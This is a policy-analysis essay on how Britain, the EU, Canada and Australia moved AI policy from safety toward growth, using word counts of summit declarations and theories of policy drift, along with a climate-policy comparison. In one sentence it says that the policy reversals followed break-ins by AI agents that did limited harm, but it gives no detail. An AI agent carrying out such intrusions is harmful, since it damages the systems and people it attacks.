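*Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), a hand-coded study of the Swedish public debate, found that arguments about short-term risks became more prominent after the release of ChatGPT, while arguments about long-term risks were rare. A single category for all risks would have hidden this difference. The study also found that academics led the discussion more than politicians did.

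*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025) argues that the Paris summit confirmed a change in agenda from safety to action and faster innovation. It closely analyses the language of AI executives and politicians but doesn't count words in the summit declarations, which are short enough to count by hand.

### Counting the summit declarations

The full text of the Bletchley Park declaration comes from the UK government, the Paris text from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), and the New Delhi text from the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). The count covers only the body of each declaration, without titles, section headings, footnotes or signatories. It includes plurals, "risk-based" and "pro-innovation", but does not count "cybersecurity" as "security". The figures in brackets are rates per 1,000 words.

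| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total words | 1,135 | 796 | 891 |
| "Safety" | 12 (10.6) | 4 (5.0) | 0 |
| "Risk" | 18 (15.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| "Security" | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 2 (2.2) |
| "Trust" | 1 (0.9) | 1 (1.3) | 1 (1.1) |
| "Growth" | 2 (1.8) | 1 (1.3) | 1 (1.1) |
| "Innovation" | 2 (1.8) | 3 (3.8) | 3 (3.4) |
| "Safety" and "risk" for each use of "growth" or "innovation" | 7.5 | 1.25 | 0 |

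"Safety" or "risk" appears 30 times in the Bletchley Park text, five times in the Paris text and never in the New Delhi text. "Growth" and "innovation" together appear four times in each, so the ratio of safety words to growth words fell because the safety words disappeared.

The list of growth words is too short for that result to show that growth did not replace safety. It omits "adoption", which does not occur in the Bletchley or Paris texts but occurs six times in the New Delhi text, five of them about spreading AI. Adding it would raise New Delhi's growth total from four to ten.

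#### Treating security and trust as safety words

A defender of the later summits could argue that governments had only changed their vocabulary. To check this, the next table shows results for progressively wider lists of safety terms. Each cell gives the number of safety terms per 1,000 words, followed by the ratio of safety terms to uses of "growth" and "innovation". The related forms are "safe", "secure", "trusted", "trustworthy", "trustworthiness" and "cybersecurity".

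| Words counted as safety language | Bletchley Park | Paris | New Delhi |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Safety" and "risk" | 26.4; 7.5 | 6.3; 1.25 | 0; 0 |
| The same, plus "security" and "trust" | 28.2; 8.0 | 7.5; 1.5 | 3.4; 0.75 |
| The same, plus all related forms | 33.5; 9.5 | 16.3; 3.25 | 7.9; 1.75 |
| All forms of "safety", "security" and "trust", but not "risk" | 17.6; 5.0 | 15.1; 3.0 | 7.9; 1.75 |

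The three texts stay in the same order in every recount, but the size of the fall depends on the word list. From Bletchley Park to Paris, the rate drops by three quarters on the original list, by about half when the list includes all related forms, and by only a seventh when "risk" is removed from that longer list. New Delhi's rate is less than half of Bletchley Park's on each of these lists.

So the finding about Paris depends heavily on including "risk" in the word list. The word should stay, because it refers to something that might go wrong, whereas "trustworthy" mostly describes AI that everybody would want. Half of the 12 safety, security and trust words in the Paris text come from the phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy", which occurs twice. The signatories still wanted AI to have good qualities, but they had nearly stopped naming dangers.

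Classifying the texts by paragraph gives a slightly different result. Between half and two thirds of the Bletchley text is mainly about risks or measures against them. The exact share depends on one long paragraph that begins with risk and moves on to international cooperation, which two coders could easily classify differently. The share is roughly a tenth in the Paris and New Delhi texts. New Delhi does not fall below Paris by this measure because it has a section on secure and trusted AI, although that section names no particular danger.

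These are complete texts, so the differences aren't due to sampling error. But the counts are small, so a small edit can change the rates a lot. Three of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris text are in one paragraph of 69 words, and one of those is in the name of the Bletchley summit. Deleting that paragraph would have lowered the rate for "safety" by almost three quarters.

### How counts mislead

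#### Differences of genre

The three declarations are fairly comparable, since governments negotiated all of them for summits in the same series. Most other documents are less comparable, because a prime minister's speech, a growth strategy and a statute use different words even when the policy behind them is the same. Iluobe and Selvan found such differences within single governments. They rated attention to safety as medium to high in Ethiopia's national strategy but low in its speeches, and as high in Nigeria's strategy but medium in its speeches. South Africa's speeches scored a little higher than its strategy. Comparing one year's strategy with the next year's speech could therefore suggest that a government had retreated from safety when it had not.

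The starting date causes a similar problem. Tjondronegoro's *Strategic AI Governance* (2024) reviewed the strategies that leading countries published between 2017 and 2021, and found governments already presenting themselves as catalysts for AI adoption. Britain's 2021 strategy aimed to keep the country a "global AI superpower". Sunak's speech in October 2023 came at a peak, so if a count starts there, almost anything afterwards will look like a decline. A count starting in 2021 would show a rise first. Both counts would be accurate, but they measure change from different baselines.

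#### Names and titles

Britain's AI Safety Institute was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, so a mention of it counts towards "safety" before that date and "security" afterwards, regardless of what its researchers were working on. Naming the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley also adds to the count for "safety", whatever the rest of the text says. Researchers should remove the names of institutions and events before counting, or report the results with and without them.

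Copies of the same document can also differ. The French presidency's copy of the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) has a title and footnotes that the Canadian copy lacks, and it lists Estonia twice. One footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI. This limit does not by itself explain why the statement omits severe risks, because according to the footnote, previous summits took the same approach, and the governments at those summits still mentioned catastrophic harm.

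#### Boilerplate

Officials reuse phrases that earlier negotiators accepted, such as "safe, secure and trustworthy", because nobody will object to them. The repetition shows that governments had not renounced safety, but it is a poor measure of how much attention they gave it. One solution is to count each stock phrase once per document.

Chatbots are now another source of boilerplate. PoliticsHome found that speakers in the British parliament had said "I rise to speak" 601 times in part of 2025, compared with 131 times in the first eight months of 2024. A Labour MP blamed ChatGPT. Researchers from Edinburgh Napier University and a Swedish university examined about 4,200 proposals submitted at Westminster and identified AI-assisted text in 243, a share that grew each year. Detectors make mistakes, but AI-assisted text can still distort word counts. If a chatbot tends to add a sentence about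 "responsible innovation", the term will become more common in Hansard even if no MP has changed their mind.

#### Words that cost nothing

A minister can add the word "safe" to a document without spending money or upsetting companies. Iluobe and Selvan think the safety language in African strategies probably goes beyond what the institutions behind it can carry out. The same caution applies to rich countries, including Britain in autumn 2026.

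Other words in a text suggest how firmly governments meant to commit themselves. Governments "resolve" to do something four times in the Bletchley Declaration but never in the New Delhi declaration, where they "take note" of things six times. "Voluntary" does not appear in the Bletchley text and appears once in the Paris text. It appears ten times in the New Delhi text, more often than all forms of "safety", "security" and "trust" combined. None of the three declarations is binding, so this is a difference in tone, but it is still useful because drafters argue over verbs much more than adjectives.

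### Measuring budgets, statutes and powers alongside words

A count of safety language is most useful alongside figures that are harder to change. The best spending measure is what a government actually spent each year on testing frontier models and on safety research. Announced totals are a poor substitute because they may cover several years, and ministers can announce the same sum twice. Britain's published figures for the Institute have too many gaps to form a yearly series. Spending on defence against ordinary cybercrime should be counted separately.

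Researchers can measure legal change by counting the duties on frontier developers that are in force, excluding those that ministers have only promised or proposed. Delays are easy to measure in months. The EU's omnibus delays the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring by 16 months and does not delay those for general-purpose models. These figures describe the change more precisely than any count of the word "competitiveness" in the Commission's proposal. But they don't capture exemptions, so the record should also include which systems can stay on the market without complying.

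To measure powers, researchers should record whether a public body can demand a model before release, order the developer to reduce a risk, stop the release or impose a fine. They should also record whether it has used each power, since an unused power does little. Where developers give access voluntarily, as in Britain, the nearest equivalent is how much testers saw before release.

Combining all this into a single safety score would be a mistake. For Britain in autumn 2026, an average would suggest moderate progress and hide that the country still had no duties on frontier developers in force.

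## Retreat by consensus and polarization compared

Britain, the European Union, Canada and Australia all gave safety a lower priority, but in different ways. The table covers 2023 to June 2026, before the return to safety that autumn.

| | Britain | European Union | Canada | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who governed | Conservatives, then Labour from July 2024 | Centre-right, centre-left and liberals together | Liberals throughout | Labor since 2022 |
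| What the opposition did | Conservatives attacked the delay without asking for the bill; Liberal Democrats asked for it | The Left mostly voted against the omnibus; groups furthest to the right mostly abstained | Conservatives opposed AIDA and offered no alternative | Coalition took no clear side on the guardrails |
| Words | From catastrophe to growth | From risk to competitiveness | From risk to economic benefits | Opportunity first, safety third |
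| Law | Frontier AI bill promised, never introduced | High-risk rules delayed by 12 to 16 months; frontier duties kept | AIDA lapsed and ministers did not revive it | Mandatory guardrails dropped |
| Money | £240 million promised to the Institute | More than 125 staff at the AI Office in 2025 | C$50 million over five years for a new institute | A$29.9 million for a new institute |
| Powers over frontier developers | None | Enforcement due in August 2026, as planned | None | None |

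Ministers talked less about danger in all four places, yet none of these governments is known to have cut safety spending. They retreated on legal rules, nearly all of which companies had not yet had to obey. Only Britain changed its governing party, so something other than elections must have pushed these governments in the same direction.

### Why governments of different parties converged

Weak growth is the most obvious candidate explanation. The economist Jonathan Portes notes in the essay collection *Policy Landscape 2026* (Resolution Foundation and UK in Changing Europe, 2026) that British output per person was still roughly at its 2019 level. It would have been 30 percent higher if the trend before 2008 had continued. Debt interest took £1 in every £12 of public spending. A government in that position will be tempted by the prospect of AI bringing growth without higher taxes. Simon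 Case's account of Labour's first months fits this explanation well, as does the EU's change of tone after Draghi's report.

But British growth was also poor in 2023, when Sunak was warning that humanity might lose control of AI. By 2025, ministers had come to believe AI would fix the problem. Weak growth is also a better reason to build data centres than to drop a frontier AI bill, since the bill would have cost the Treasury very little.

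American pressure explains some of the timing in Britain, where ministers reportedly delayed the bill to stay in line with the Trump administration. It explains the other cases poorly. AIDA died two weeks before Trump returned to office. The EU kept its duties on frontier developers, most of them American, and delayed rules on hiring tools and lifts, which also apply to many European firms. Canada's AI minister did argue that his country could hardly regulate alone while the United States showed no interest, but that is a reaction to American policy, not evidence of pressure.

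Competition for investment fits all four cases as an explanation. Every government wanted data centres and AI companies, and each could fear that stricter rules would send them elsewhere. Even LabourList's *The political stakes of AI are rising, and Labour needs answers fast*, an April 2026 opinion piece that urged Labour to stand up to big tech, argued that Britain was too dependent on American technology investment to treat AI as a harm to resist. But a government that wants investment doesn't have to conclude that it must offer weak rules. In Australia, Albanese later used the companies' need for land and electricity as a reason to set terms for them.

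The evidence on lobbying is clearest in the EU, where the Commission proposed a delay four months after executives had asked for a pause. But late technical standards gave the Commission a separate reason to delay, so the timing doesn't prove that the request worked. In Britain, Labour postponed rules that the frontier companies had mostly accepted. Quiet lobbying leaves few traces, and some politicians suspected it. City AM reported that after Tony Blair called on ministers to put AI at the centre of economic policy, Zack Polanski of the Green Party questioned Blair's ties to the technology sector and asked ministers to be more transparent about such ties.

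Advisers who served both parties can explain continuity in Britain but not the direction of policy. Matt Clifford advised both Sunak and Starmer, so he was there when safety language peaked and when the government turned away from it. No equivalent adviser is known in the other three cases.

Low public attention removes a political risk of the shift, whereas these other explanations supply a motive for it. The day after Burnham took office, Coleman (2026), in *Andy Burnham needs a ‘sovereign and safe AI’ policy*, doubted that the new prime minister's constituents "were losing sleep over access to Fable 5". That is one columnist's guess, but polling is consistent with it. Immigration was the most frequently cited concern in Ipsos's regular survey in almost every month of the year to September 2026. People did worry about AI when pollsters asked. In City AM's June poll, 67 percent thought it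 would replace jobs faster than it created them, but few of them seem to have put it first when choosing a party.

The Australian case supports this, since the government announced binding duties on frontier developers only after the Medicare breach became public. Competition for investment probably gave governments a reason to retreat, and low public attention made it politically easy, while American pressure affected when Britain retreated. Lobbying may have mattered more than the public record shows.

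### When every party wants the same thing

Political scientists call an issue a valence issue when nearly everybody wants the same outcome, such as less corruption, and the parties compete over who can deliver it. Stokes (1963), in *Spatial Models of Party Competition*, criticised the familiar picture of politics as a line from left to right, along which parties move to get closer to voters. That picture works for position issues, on which people want different things, but not for valence issues. Prohibition was a position issue, since some Americans wanted alcohol banned and others did not.

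*When Voters and Parties Agree* (Green 2007) argued that British politics had become largely a contest of competence, because the main parties and voters had converged on the left-right questions that used to divide them. The debate over AI growth fits this description. When the Conservatives accused Labour of squandering Britain's lead in AI, they were criticizing its competence rather than its aim of AI growth.

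Competition of this kind can push a government to do more, because an opposition can gain a good deal by demanding more of something popular. British parties broadly agree on raising defence spending, and the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats press Labour to raise it faster. When Starmer banned social media for under-16s, the Conservatives supported the ban in principle and claimed that their campaigning had forced it.

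Safe AI is popular too, but the parties didn't bid against each other on it in the same way, partly because voters can't see the results. They can tell whether a hospital waiting list has grown, but not whether the Institute had three weeks or three days with a new model. Nothing happens when testing works, and nothing may happen for years even when it fails. This makes it hard for an opposition party to win votes with an argument about competence, because voters can't check it.

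Agreeing on safety also does not commit anyone to a particular rule. Compulsory pre-release testing is a position issue, because people who all want safe AI can disagree about whether the state should require it. In *Policy Landscape 2026*, Will Moy, who runs the research network the Campbell Collaboration, describes how the parties differed by September 2026. The Conservatives stressed good relations with the industry, and the Liberal Democrats wanted independence from American technology companies. Reform UK promised a "pro-innovation environment", while the Greens wanted ministers to "slam on the brakes" on approving data centres. Voters who cared mainly about frontier models would have learned little from these positions.

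### Drift and quiet dismantling

A policy can weaken without anyone repealing it. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, studied why Americans had less protection against illness and lost income than in earlier decades, although most public programmes remained. He called one cause drift, which occurs when a policy's effects change without much change to the policy itself, usually because circumstances have changed.

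One of his examples is a pensions law that Congress passed in 1974. A little-noticed clause exempted employers' self-financed health plans from state regulation, and many companies switched to such plans. As more people lost insurance, states tried to extend coverage but found that they could not regulate these employers. To keep the exemption, the companies only had to stop Congress from revising the clause.

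Hacker sets out four ways policy can change. Which one occurs depends on how hard it is for the people running a policy to use it for new purposes, and how hard it is to pass a new law.

| Kind of change | When Hacker expects it | His American example | Closest AI case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift: the policy stays the same while circumstances change | Both are hard | Public programmes that cover fewer of the risks people face | British voluntary testing, while models became more capable |
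| Conversion: officials or companies use the policy for new ends | Converting is easy, legislating is hard | Employers restructuring subsidised workplace benefits | Kyle's changes to the Institute's remit |
| Layering: lawmakers add a new policy and leave the old one | Converting is hard, legislating is easier | Tax breaks for private retirement accounts | Growth reports by British regulators, on top of their existing duties |
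| Revision: lawmakers change or abolish the policy | Both are easy | The 1996 welfare reform | The EU's omnibus |

The theory explains the Institute well. No statute set out its purpose, so Kyle could remove bias from its remit by announcement. The theory explains the missing frontier bill less well. Hacker expects drift where legislation is hard to pass, as in the United States, with its two chambers, presidential veto and frequently divided government. Labour had a very large Commons majority and could have passed a narrow bill.

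British ministers can't plausibly claim that the drift was accidental, since both parties had acknowledged the gap in the law. Labour ministers may have been undecided about what they wanted rather than opposed to the bill. Breese reported that in October 2026 the government was still struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address.

Other researchers have looked at how visibly politicians weaken a policy. *Dismantling Public Policy* (Bauer, Jordan and colleagues, 2012) groups cases by whether politicians cut a policy openly, let it decay, or only made a show of cutting it. *Policy dismantling at EU level* (Gravey and Jordan) describes a fuller version by Michael Bauer and Christoph Knill, which classifies cases by whether politicians actually decided to dismantle something and whether they wanted people to notice.

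- In dismantling by default, politicians take no decision and attract no attention. They leave a policy as it is while conditions change, which is close to Hacker's drift. Britain's voluntary testing belongs here.
- In arena shifting, they decide to move a policy somewhere else, such as another level of government, without drawing attention to it. The EU's transfer of AI in machinery to the machinery law is a partial example, though it will only count as dismantling if the new requirements are weaker.
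- In symbolic dismantling, they announce cuts loudly and then make few. The Institute's new name is fairly close to this, since its work on weapons and loss of control continued, but the work on bias really did stop.
- In active dismantling, they cut openly and want credit for it. The omnibus comes closest, although the Commission denied that it was lowering protection.

Gravey and Jordan's study of EU environmental policy from 1992 to 2016 explains why such attempts often fail. Demands to cut red tape were common throughout the period, but they found very little dismantling. In 1992 the British government asked the Commission for a list of laws to drop. The Commission offered to drop 20 proposals that had not yet become law, but no existing legislation. Britain's own list, which leaked to the press, named 37 existing laws, but other governments did not unite behind it. Early efforts were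 mostly symbolic, and supporters of later ones failed to assemble a large enough coalition.

The AI omnibus took eight months from proposal to law. The three main centrist groups voted together, giving its supporters the coalition that the environmental campaigns had lacked. Most of the rules it changed had also not yet taken effect. Nobody had yet received the Act's promised protection against biased hiring tools, so no group stood to lose something it was used to having.

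The next changes may be harder to spot. Pollex and Lenschow (2019) argue in *Many faces of dismantling* that the EU can weaken an environmental law after adopting it, through the technical acts that implement it. Many such acts are still to come in AI policy, including the Commission's decision on where product laws can replace parts of the AI Act, and few people outside the affected industries will follow the details.

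### Which is worse for safety policy

The first argument against retreat by consensus is that it left no voting record. The legislatures of Britain, Canada and Australia never voted to give up the planned AI rules, so a voter who disliked the change would have had trouble finding out whom to blame. Because no large party promised to adopt them, ministers had no rival policy to fear at the next election, and nobody was drafting one for a future government to use.

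In its defence, a quiet retreat leaves much of the existing policy in place. No British party had promised to close the Institute, so no minister had to close it to prove a point. A government that has never attacked a policy can also return to it without much embarrassment. Australia and Britain both reversed course without needing an election. Albanese announced binding duties on frontier developers less than a year after his government had dropped the guardrails, and Burnham's ministers changed their language within about four months.

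Both reversals followed break-ins by AI agents that, luckily, did limited direct harm. Returning to safety policy only after an accident gives poor protection against an accident too severe to recover from, which is the main danger frontier safety policy is meant to address.

Polarization would at least have kept one party advocating for AI safety. A party that has staked its reputation on an issue has good reason to draft bills, demand votes and embarrass ministers who miss their own deadlines. It can also bring a detailed plan when it wins power. Labour put some of this pressure on Sunak in 2023 and 2024, but it faded once Labour took office because the Conservatives did not take it up.

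A drawback of polarization is that policy can change at every election. A British law often takes a year or more to pass, and a new regulator might need another year or two to recruit staff and write rules. Since parliaments last five years at most, even a regulator set up quickly might work for only two or three years before a party that had promised to abolish it could win. Developers would have reason to delay complying with its rules, and good engineers to take more secure jobs elsewhere. Some people will also reject a sensible test because the other party proposed it.

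Whether consensus or polarization does more harm depends largely on whether a safety law is already working when the parties agree or divide. Agreement protects an existing law, while polarization puts it at risk. If there is no law, polarization has less to destroy, and a party that advocates for safety is more valuable. The EU had binding duties for frontier AI when its centre parties turned to competitiveness, and those duties survived. Britain's parties turned to growth before anyone had written equivalent duties, so safety suffered the neglect that can come with agreement, and Britain got few of agreement's benefits.

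### British climate policy as a test

British climate policy has gone through both consensus and polarization. In 2006 David Cameron, who was trying to change the Conservatives' image, called for a climate bill, and Tony Blair's Labour government promised one that autumn. This was a useful form of valence competition, with each party trying to look more serious than the other. Only a handful of MPs voted against the Climate Change Act in 2008.

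The Act set a legally binding target for emissions in 2050. Every five years ministers must set a carbon budget, a limit on emissions over a five-year period that starts about 12 years later. An independent Climate Change Committee advises on the budgets and reports each year on progress, and ministers have to reply to Parliament. The Act outlasted five Conservative prime ministers. One of them, Theresa May, tightened the target from an 80 percent cut to net zero.

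British emissions are now about half their 1990 level. The Act did not cause all of that fall, since emissions were already falling before 2008 and wind power later became much cheaper. It also did not prevent neglect during the years when the parties agreed. In 2015 Conservative ministers left the Act untouched but changed the planning rules in a way that almost stopped new onshore wind farms in England. Rosa Hodgkin of the Institute for Government writes in *Policy Landscape 2026* that preparing the country for floods and heatwaves has been the "Cinderella" of climate policy under successive governments.

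Hodgkin writes that there is no longer any political consensus on the need to reach net zero. In October 2025 Kemi Badenoch said that a Conservative majority would repeal the Climate Change Act. Ward (2025) disputes her reasons in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Self (2026) reports in *Badenoch orders Tory candidates to sign ‘covenant’ on leaving ECHR* that every Conservative candidate at the next election must now commit to repeal. Reform UK also attacks the net zero target.

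The Act was still in force in December 2026, and the next general election need not happen until 2029. Polarization had therefore not led to the repeal of any climate law so far, though it might lead to the repeal of the whole Act at once. An attack on a policy from one side evidently doesn't guarantee a strong defence from the other, which is the benefit polarization is supposed to bring. Starmer's government did buy record amounts of renewable power, but it had begun that work before Badenoch's pledge. Hodgkin finds the Greens surprisingly quiet on climate and sees little competition on the left to do more. Burnham has talked mainly about the cost of energy.

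The climate case supports agreement over polarization, but only when the parties pass a law while they still share the concern. They did this for climate, so opponents now have to win an election and repeal the Act in public. British concern about frontier AI was strongest in 2023 and led to an institute and a set of promises. Ministers could let those promises lapse without asking Parliament. A large renewable energy industry also depends on climate policy, whereas far fewer firms make money from testing AI.

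### The American contrast

In the United States, AI safety became a party issue much faster. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share safety test results with the government. Republicans promised in their 2024 platform to repeal it, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. He could do this without Congress because it was an order and not a statute. In June 2025 his administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

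Much like the British institute, the American one dropped "safety" from its name but kept testing models. The Trump administration banned the export of Anthropic's models in 2026 and wanted to review new models before the British did, which suggests that it was still interested in what the models could do after removing Biden's rule.

The party divide was also shallow. In September 2025 Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed compulsory federal testing of the most advanced models. By April 2026, according to LabourList, AI had grown in importance to American voters more than any other issue over the previous year. Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez on the left were supporting efforts to slow AI development, while part of Trump's movement was turning to a populist agenda on AI. These groups want different policies, and worry about jobs or powerful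 companies differs from worry about losing control of AI. But their overlap gives safety laws possible supporters in both parties, and makes either party less likely to treat opposition to every such law as a test of loyalty.

### What would make safety policy last

Hacker lists three things that tend to make a policy durable: creating large organisations that are expensive to set up, benefiting sizeable organised groups, and making long-term commitments that people plan around. Britain's frontier AI policy has a small version of the first in the Institute and some of the second in the assurance industry, but without a law it has almost none of the third.

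#### Statutory powers

Putting powers in a statute helps protect them against both dangers, because a minister can't let them lapse by saying nothing and a hostile successor needs a vote to repeal them. Biden's order lasted 15 months, while the Climate Change Act has lasted 18 years, though the two differ in many other ways. The EU's frontier duties are better evidence, since they survived a revision of the AI Act that delayed its high-risk rules.

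The high-risk rules were also in a statute, so legislation alone does not make rules durable. They were vulnerable partly because the Act gave them a distant start date, and businesses spent the interval asking for more time. A British government that wanted a durable frontier law should bring at least some duties into force quickly. Incident reporting would suit this because it needs few technical standards. Duties already in force can still be weakened, however, as the EU did with its duty to train staff in AI.

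#### Protected budgets

A multi-year budget lets a testing body hire people and buy computing power without worrying about each annual spending round. Making the budget a legal target protects it less than it seems to. In 2015 Parliament, with support from all the main parties, set a legal target of spending 0.7 percent of Britain's national income on foreign aid. The Conservatives cut aid to 0.5 percent in 2021, and in 2025 Labour announced a further cut, to 0.3 percent by 2027. Ministers did not have to repeal the law, because it only requires them to explain a missed target to Parliament.

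Aid had cross-party support, but few British voters depended on it, and AI model testing is in a similar position. The Institute's funding will probably be safer if other organisations come to rely on its work. Banks and electricity companies that use its findings to protect their own systems would notice a cut and complain.

#### Reporting duties

Reporting duties are the best remedy for neglect, because they provide some of the scrutiny that is lost when there is no opposition. The Climate Change Committee told Parliament in June 2026 that the pace of emissions cuts had to almost double for Britain to meet its 2030 target. No party had to ask for that assessment, and ministers could not prevent it. The High Court has also enforced the duties in the Act. In 2022 and again in 2024 it ruled that the government's climate plans were unlawful, partly because ministers had approved them without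 enough information on whether the policies would work. The government had to produce new plans.

Parliament can learn from a report that a policy is failing, but the policy will change only if someone cares enough to act. The committee has warned for years that Britain is badly prepared for extreme weather, and successive governments have mostly carried on as before.

A similar duty for frontier AI would be easy to write. Each year the Institute could report which of the most capable models it had tested before release, how long it had with each one, and which companies had ignored its advice. Ministers would have to reply by a fixed date, and the Institute could tell a committee in private any details that would help attackers. The duty would not require any foreign developer's agreement. Even if the Institute never received a model, Parliament would learn that it was missing.
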